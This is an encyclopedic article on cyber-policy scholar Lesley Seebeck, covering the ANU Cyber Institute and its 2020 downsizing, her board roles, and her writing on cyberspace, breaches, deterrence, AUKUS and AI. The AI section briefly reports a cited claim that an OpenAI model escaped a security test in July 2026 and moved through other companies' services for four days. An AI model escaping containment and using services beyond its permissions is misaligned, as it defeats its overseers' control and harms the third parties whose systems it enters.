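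In *Submission*, Seebeck (2019) made a similar case to the government, which was preparing a new cyber security strategy. She called cyber a "wicked problem", meaning one that people cannot neatly define or permanently solve. She warned that separate fixes were unlikely to work without a broader framework, and argued that treating cyber as merely a technology, with security as the only concern, had made matters worse.

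When Seebeck left the institute, she said its main achievement was the university's first graduate diploma and master's degree made up entirely of micro-credentials, according to The Canberra Times' *ANU Cyber Institute to become virtual as budget cuts begin to bite*. A micro-credential is a short course with its own certificate, and students can combine several into a degree. The format suits people who already have jobs, so it fitted the institute's aim of training staff for government and industry.

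It is less clear how far these degrees got. In its October 2020 proposal, the engineering college listed the Cyber Institute's programs as "N/A" and included no cyber security degrees among those that would continue. The "N/A" may mean little, since the college entered the same for another institute that was contributing strongly to teaching, and the degrees may have belonged to another part of the university. How many students enrolled or graduated is unknown.

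There is little evidence of what the institute achieved in research, events or partnerships with business. In its proposal, the college credited the other two institutes with research contracts or growing outside funding, but recorded only financial problems for Seebeck's. She had only a little over two years to build a research body, including the first months of the pandemic. Still, the broad research program that the university announced in 2017 left few visible results.

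### The 2019 data breach

In 2019 the ANU disclosed that an intruder had broken into its network and gained access to personal data. An earlier breach had become public on 6 July 2018, a few weeks before Seebeck started, according to headlines in iTnews' *Latest News*.

There is no public evidence that the Cyber Institute was involved in the response to the 2019 breach, though its staff may have given informal advice. The institute was a research and teaching body, and the university's chief information security officer, Suthagar Seevaratnam, was responsible for its information security strategy, according to ANU's *Better cyber futures*. He had moved to the university in September 2018 from the Bureau of Meteorology, where he and Seebeck had worked at the same time.

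When she left, Seebeck told The Canberra Times that the university had "had its own cybersecurity experience" and would need to keep working on the issue.

### The end of the institute

The pandemic cut the ANU's income from students, and in July 2020 the university was forecasting a deficit of $219 million for the year, excluding investment returns. It decided to reduce its annual spending by $103 million. The engineering college's budget for 2021 was more than $13 million below the figure planned under Reimagine.

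The ANU College of Engineering and Computer Science began turning the Cyber Institute into a "virtual institute" that July. It said the institute could not continue in the existing financial conditions because its revenue and projected revenue were "incompatible with the cost base". The college's *Change Implementation Plan* (2020) lists this change and the closure of the Reimagine project office as the college's only notable structural savings that year.

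The pandemic explains why the university needed to save money, but the other two innovation institutes did better:

| Institute | Started | College's assessment in October 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A Institute (artificial intelligence) | 2017 | Strong interest in its courses, growing outside funding | Moved into a new school |
| Cyber Institute | 2018 | Revenue too low for its costs | Became virtual |
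| Software Innovation Institute | 2019 | Numerous research contracts, strong contribution to teaching | Moved into the new schools |

The college therefore seems to have chosen the Cyber Institute for cuts because it earned too little. Without the institute's accounts, it is impossible to tell whether it was already struggling before the pandemic or had not had time to build up an income.

The virtual institute was to be a network of cyber specialists from across the university, with no premises of its own. When The Canberra Times reported the change, the university had not set the institute's budget and was still deciding what would happen to the existing staff. It is unclear what the network did afterwards. The college's timeline, in ANU's *Australia's national university*, includes the institute's founding but nothing about its work after 2020.

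Schmidt told staff by email that Seebeck would step aside as chief executive from 30 October 2020. He said she had acknowledged the university's difficult circumstances, which made it hard to develop and deliver hands-on courses. The newspaper presented her departure as part of the university's savings, but it is not clear whether she chose to leave or the university ended her job. She stayed on as an honorary professor and planned to focus on writing.

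## Advisory roles and public writing since 2019

In February 2019, while still running the Cyber Institute, Seebeck joined her first known outside board, the Naval Shipbuilding Advisory Board. It advised the federal government on its plans to build warships and submarines in Australia. She left the board in 2020, according to Strategic Analysis Australia's *About SAA*, but neither the month nor the advice she gave is public. After leaving the institute in October 2020, she turned to consulting, board work and writing.

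| Role | Dates | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Member, Naval Shipbuilding Advisory Board | February 2019 to 2020 | Ended |
| Honorary professor, ANU | From about October 2020 | Probably current |
| Senior fellow, Strategic Analysis Australia | From 2023 or earlier | Still on its website in July |
| Chief executive, Cyber21 | Not published | Unknown |
| Chair, National Institute of Strategic Resilience | Not published | Unknown |
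| Co-founder and co-chief executive, Geomastery Advisory | From about 2024 | Current |

Most profiles of her are undated, and such pages can be wrong for years. In August 2022, *Cyberworld*, an article of hers reprinted by Open Forum, still described her as the Cyber Institute's chief executive.

Strategic Analysis Australia is a small defence and security think tank that publishes commentary and does paid research. Its website listed Seebeck as a senior fellow in July 2026, but the page has a 2023 copyright notice and may be out of date. Her biography there also lists an earlier post as assistant secretary for defence, security and intelligence at the Department of Finance, which she probably held at some time between 2009 and 2013.

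LittleSis' *Leadership & Staff* lists Seebeck as chief executive of Cyber21 and chair of the National Institute of Strategic Resilience, a not-for-profit. Cyber21 is probably the private consulting practice that the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, mentions in its note on her. Canberra Grammar School's *Ms Alison Howe*, a profile of the resilience institute's co-founder, describes Howe's work there on the resilience of democracy, society, infrastructure and digital systems.

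Seebeck's role at Geomastery Advisory, a consultancy on national security, the economy and emerging technology, is the most clearly current, because the firm's newsletter was still appearing in 2026. Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter, *Dead Reckoning*, lists Christopher Lyon and Seebeck as the authors and puts paying subscribers only in the tens. The newsletter dropped its paywall in mid-2026 in an effort to reach more decision-makers.

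### Cyberspace as something people build

In *Why the fifth domain is different* (2019), Seebeck argued that cyberspace does not belong with the other four domains in which armed forces fight (land, sea, air and space). Armed forces have to adapt to those four because they are natural. People designed and built cyberspace, including its cables, data centres and computer chips, so a country can change it as well as operate in it. She wanted Western governments to ask which form of cyberspace would best suit their interests and which would suit them least.

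Seebeck preferred an open internet centred on individuals, which she contrasted with China's system of filtering and control. She wrote that Western governments had helped create the internet but had then left its development to technology companies with commercial aims. She made the same basic point in *We must humanise cyber*, an interview with Denham Sadler of InnovationAus, saying that nobody can change the air but "cyber is something we've created".

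She developed the idea in the 2022 article that Open Forum reprinted, writing that in cyber "the technology is the terrain". A software update alters cyberspace, whereas a ship doesn't change the sea it moves through. An attacker's way in can disappear overnight while another opens elsewhere, so plans that depend on a stable battlefield are likely to fail.

Governments also do not know what they have to defend. Some of their systems are so old that the vendors no longer support them. Staff add others unofficially, such as a server under a desk or an online service bought with a personal credit card. Private companies design and run most of the rest.

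This later article makes the 2019 conclusion harder to accept. If no government understands its own systems and companies control most of them, it is unclear how a government could shape cyberspace to suit the nation. Seebeck called for new strategies and forms of governance but did not say who would shape cyberspace. People also reshape land and sea, for example by building dykes and harbours, so the contrast between cyberspace and nature is not absolute. Her points about the speed of change and private ownership are stronger.

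The government's 2023 Defence Strategic Review treated cyber as one of five domains in which the armed forces must operate together. Seebeck (2023), in *Cyber and the seven questions posed by the Defence Strategic Review*, objected that this made cyber look equivalent to the others, when it affects operations in all of them. The Australian Department of Defence's *Cyber domain* makes the practical case for the official approach. The department's cyber specialists go on operations in Australia and overseas to protect the networks that other forces need. This account does not refute Seebeck's objection, because the armed forces can need such specialists whether or not cyber is equivalent to the other domains.

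### Blame and learning from breaches

In *People are not the problem in cyber-security*, published in November 2019, Seebeck opposed firing staff who make mistakes or controlling everything they do. According to Open Forum, she expected better results from slowly building people's skills and an understanding of the whole system.

Her reason, which she gave in her interview with Sadler, was that security incidents often result from business decisions and will happen again unless somebody explains why they happened. Firing an employee for opening a malicious email, for instance, does nothing about an earlier decision to put off repairs to the network. She suggested that organisations tell stories about their failures, which she compared to Greek tragedies about pride and complacency. Her argument does not excuse the executives who made the decisions.

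In *Breaking cyber's endless loop*, Seebeck (2023) called for a cyber safety review board like the one the United States had set up in 2022. Independent experts would investigate major incidents without assigning blame, then publish their findings and recommendations. Strict confidentiality would encourage companies to cooperate.

Seebeck wrote that Australian organisations other than the ANU had published little about their own breaches. She said the deceptive emails reproduced in the ANU's report on the 2019 breach had been "an eye-opener" for senior executives in Canberra. She warned that Australia had less expertise than the United States and that the government would have to accept criticism of its own performance.

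The Cyber Security Act 2024 created a similar body, the Cyber Incident Review Board. There is no sign that her article influenced officials, who could see the American example for themselves.

In the same article she recommended learning from Estonia, where people can see who has looked at their government records and officials face penalties for unauthorised access. Estonian agencies exchange data through a shared system called X-Road and avoid keeping unnecessary copies, which leaves less for an intruder to steal. She accepted that Australia could not adopt the whole model. Replacing old systems would be expensive, Australian security agencies had concerns about end-to-end encryption, and robo-debt had damaged public trust in the government's use of data.

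### Buying, building and paying for technology

In her December 2020 article *Avoiding the technology trap*, Seebeck disagreed with Prime Minister Scott Morrison, who had praised adopting technology, rather than innovating at home, as a source of economic returns in a speech. She told The Owl UC that Australia's economy relies on mining and finance, and that spending more on defence would not by itself produce an innovative company like Philips. She thought the impetus had to come from a mix of civilian industries, and that the university system needed an overhaul.

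Morrison's position has some merit, since a country of Australia's size cannot make everything and its businesses can gain a great deal from products developed elsewhere. Dead Reckoning's *Threat, tool, temptation* (2026) concedes that buying was arguably rational while Australia could rely completely on its alliance with the United States. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much Australia should pay to protect itself against losing a supplier.

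In March 2021, Seebeck argued in *Budget rules erode Australian government's capacity to embrace technology* that the government had to become a better manager of technology while overcoming its "fragility and emaciation", in the words of Open Forum's summary. She had seen the budget process firsthand at Finance. In April she wrote that new funding measures would help modernise government systems, but that no single measure would be enough.

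By 2023 she was warning that extra money could make things worse. Organisations often find the money by cutting something else, which shifts the risk without reducing it. A sudden increase in funding attracts unscrupulous vendors, and higher salaries can lead employers to bid against one another for the same few specialists. These warnings are consistent with her earlier complaint, because a budget can be both too small and badly designed.

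She also thought the pursuit of efficiency had weakened the government's connections with the public. Her example for The Owl UC was the Bureau of Meteorology replacing community weather observers with automatic stations. She accepted that the machines were cheaper and more reliable, but said a digital system reduces the many ways people deal with one another to an exchange of data.

### Security as an endless process

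Seebeck told The Owl UC that a goal such as becoming "the most cyber safe nation" could never be reached, because security "is a process, not an end goal". In a March 2023 article, *An endless game of whack-a-mole*, she called cyber security an "infinite game", a term from the American scholar James Carse. A finite game, such as chess, has fixed rules and a winner, while players in an infinite game try only to keep playing and can change the rules. Defenders never finish, because attackers respond to each new defence by looking for another way in.

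The government's 2023 cyber security strategy aimed to make Australia a world leader in the field by 2030. According to Dead Reckoning's *The cyber strategy trap* (2026), the government reported that it had delivered all 60 initiatives in the first stage on time and on budget, for $586.9 million. The newsletter objected that this measured whether the plan was completed, not whether it succeeded against attackers. It also cited the government's own finding that cyber staff were spending time on compliance reports instead of improving security and responding to incidents.

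That is a fair criticism of the measure, but it does not make the goal useless. "Most cyber safe" is a ranking, so one country could in principle hold first place for a time. Seebeck's objection is stronger against the idea that a country can become safe by a certain date and then stop working on it. A government could still compare itself with others if it measured results, such as how long intruders stay in its networks before anyone finds them.

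### Deterrence and the grey zone

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, usually by threatening punishment or making success unlikely. In her 2023 response to the Defence Strategic Review, Seebeck argued that it makes little sense in cyberspace. Attackers have an enormous number of opportunities, take them as they arise, and act before the victim can respond. A threat works only if the right opponent receives it, but cyber attackers are difficult to identify and try to stay hidden.

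She also questioned the review's warning that an adversary could use cyber attacks to coerce Australia. She wrote that Ukraine had reduced that danger mainly by strengthening its civilian systems, and that spectacular cyber attacks had achieved little on the battlefield. Commanders preferred bombardment because its effects were easier to predict. She considered cyber operations most useful for gathering intelligence, protecting information and misleading the enemy.

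A later disclosure complicates this view. According to *The cyber strategy trap*, the head of the security service ASIO revealed in June 2026 that an intruder in a critical infrastructure provider had been preparing for sabotage. Such access could give a foreign government a means of coercion even if cyber attacks do little on a battlefield, though the case does not prove that the threat would work.

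Much of this activity belongs to the grey zone, hostile state action short of open war. Seebeck's examples include Russian disinformation, Chinese theft of intellectual property and North Korean cybercrime to fund a nuclear program. In June 2021 she argued that Australian policy should address the reasons states compete in this way. In October 2022 she went further, writing that Russian and Chinese conduct required a fundamental rethink of the strategic logic behind national power.

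Her most concrete proposal, from June 2022, was a hybrid threat centre for the Indo-Pacific. Hybrid threats combine several methods, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The centre was meant to give countries a broader picture of these threats across the region, which could reveal a campaign that looked like unrelated incidents to each country alone. Governments would still have to decide how to respond.

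Seebeck saw the same problem in Canberra. The 2020 Defence Strategic Update had considered a role for Defence in the grey zone, but by 2023 she sensed that the department had backed away from this. She asked which agency would do the work instead, and raised the possibility of a cyber and influence organisation under civilian control. She reasoned that influence operations probably should not be in military hands because they could affect Australian society and politics. The following month, she argued in another article for Strategic Analysis Australia that the government's choice of cyber coordinator reflected its weakened capability.

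### AUKUS

AUKUS is the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed in September 2021. Broinowski writes in *AUKUS Pillar 2*, a 2024 Parliamentary Library paper, that Australia is to receive eight nuclear-powered submarines by the 2040s under Pillar One, and that Pillar Two covers other advanced technology.

Seebeck told The Owl UC that she personally supported nuclear submarines. But she said $368 billion was a lot to spend on a submarine that nobody had built yet and that might arrive too late, after Australia really needed it. She said the country could invest the money in other things. Broinowski also reported that Pillar One was likely to face pressure on industry, cost overruns and recruitment problems.

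On Pillar Two, Seebeck worried about "magic-fairy-dust" thinking, the belief that Australia could solve its problems by buying the right technology. She also said she could see no funding figure for developing capability in Australia. The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) is more favourable about Pillar Two, saying that the three governments have already done vital work, but it also reports complaints that the agenda, with eight priority areas, is too broad to produce quick results. Neither point shows whether there is funding for developing capability in Australia, since governments can make progress on joint research without a dedicated budget.

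### Artificial intelligence

Seebeck's clearest signed comment on artificial intelligence (AI) is from May 2023, when she wrote that the Defence Strategic Review had not adequately addressed the changes that technologies such as AI might require. She wanted Defence to reconsider its work practices, finances, governance and skills, which she thought belonged to the 1990s. She did not say which uses of AI the armed forces should adopt.

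*Dead Reckoning* has published much more on the subject. In 2024 it ran some posts under Seebeck's name and others under the company's, and either she or Lyon could have written its two main essays on AI from 2026. *Threat, tool, temptation* mentions nearly two decades of cyber briefings and conferences, which would fit Seebeck, and *The cyber strategy trap* returns to her idea of an infinite game. She is more likely than Lyon to have written both, but it is safer to attribute the views to the newsletter.

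*Threat, tool, temptation* begins with robo-debt, which used no AI. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly across fortnights, although many people's earnings vary, and it continued for years despite internal doubts and defeats in tribunals. Dead Reckoning concludes that the government, rather than the technology, caused the failure by giving in to the temptation to make decisions on a large scale without anyone exercising judgement or taking responsibility.

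According to the essay, AI will increase that temptation because the benefits are real. A team of five could do intelligence analysis that once took floors of people, and a small public service could offer services it could not otherwise afford. But the essay argues that every such gain requires the state to "see more, decide faster, and explain less". AI saves time by removing reviews, explanations and appeals, which also hold officials to account.

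This argument is too sweeping, because a program that detects intruders in a department's own network need not remove anyone's right to appeal. It is much more convincing for decisions about welfare, policing or migration, where a person may need to challenge the result.

A second concern is dependence on foreign companies. According to the essay, the American government used export controls in June 2026 to order Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers. The essay cites this to show that a country can lose access to a tool it does not control, even when the supplier is in an allied country.

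The newsletter contrasts Australia's many laws expanding state power online with its light regulation of AI. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 rejected mandatory safeguards and relied on existing law, and its new safety institute can monitor and advise but cannot compel. The newsletter acknowledges a strong argument for restraint when technology is changing quickly, but criticises governments for showing restraint mainly when the technology benefits the state and large platforms.

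It proposes four tests:

- A new digital power should expire, and citizens should be able to see more of what the state does as the state sees more of them.
- Every government AI system should have an identifiable person with the authority and knowledge to answer for its decisions.
- Australia should judge its independence by whether it can build, repair, audit or refuse a technology, not by whether the computers are on Australian soil.
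- The country should know what it could do on a day when its main ally was unavailable.

The second test is the easiest to apply because a tribunal could ask a department to name the person. Naming someone would not be enough if that person approved thousands of decisions without time to examine them.

In *The cyber strategy trap*, Dead Reckoning argues that the supply of skilled and patient human operators once limited how many intrusions a state could run, and that AI is removing this limit. It cites Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 of an espionage campaign, probably Chinese, in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It also describes an OpenAI model that escaped from a security test in July 2026 and moved through other companies' services for four days. It questions whether a local water utility can protect itself by filling in a self-assessment if leading laboratories cannot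 contain their own systems.

The essay also says that most successful attacks exploit basic faults, such as default passwords and missing software updates. That makes its dismissal of more regulation less persuasive, because a rule requiring utilities to fix those faults could help against both human and automated attackers. Its objection is stronger where compliance means writing reports without fixing the faults.

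On 15 July 2026, the government announced an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, focused on standards, data centres and copyright. The newsletter argues that the use of AI in cyber defence falls in a gap between the responsibilities of this office and those of the Department of Home Affairs, which runs the cyber strategy. Home Affairs' plans for the strategy's next stage include monitoring AI incidents, but the newsletter considers these plans too disconnected from AI policy to make much difference.

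Dead Reckoning's *Misreading the Map* extends the criticism to the military. It suggests that the 2026 National Defence Strategy, which cites Ukraine's experience with drones and AI-enabled targeting, may have drawn the wrong lessons from the war.
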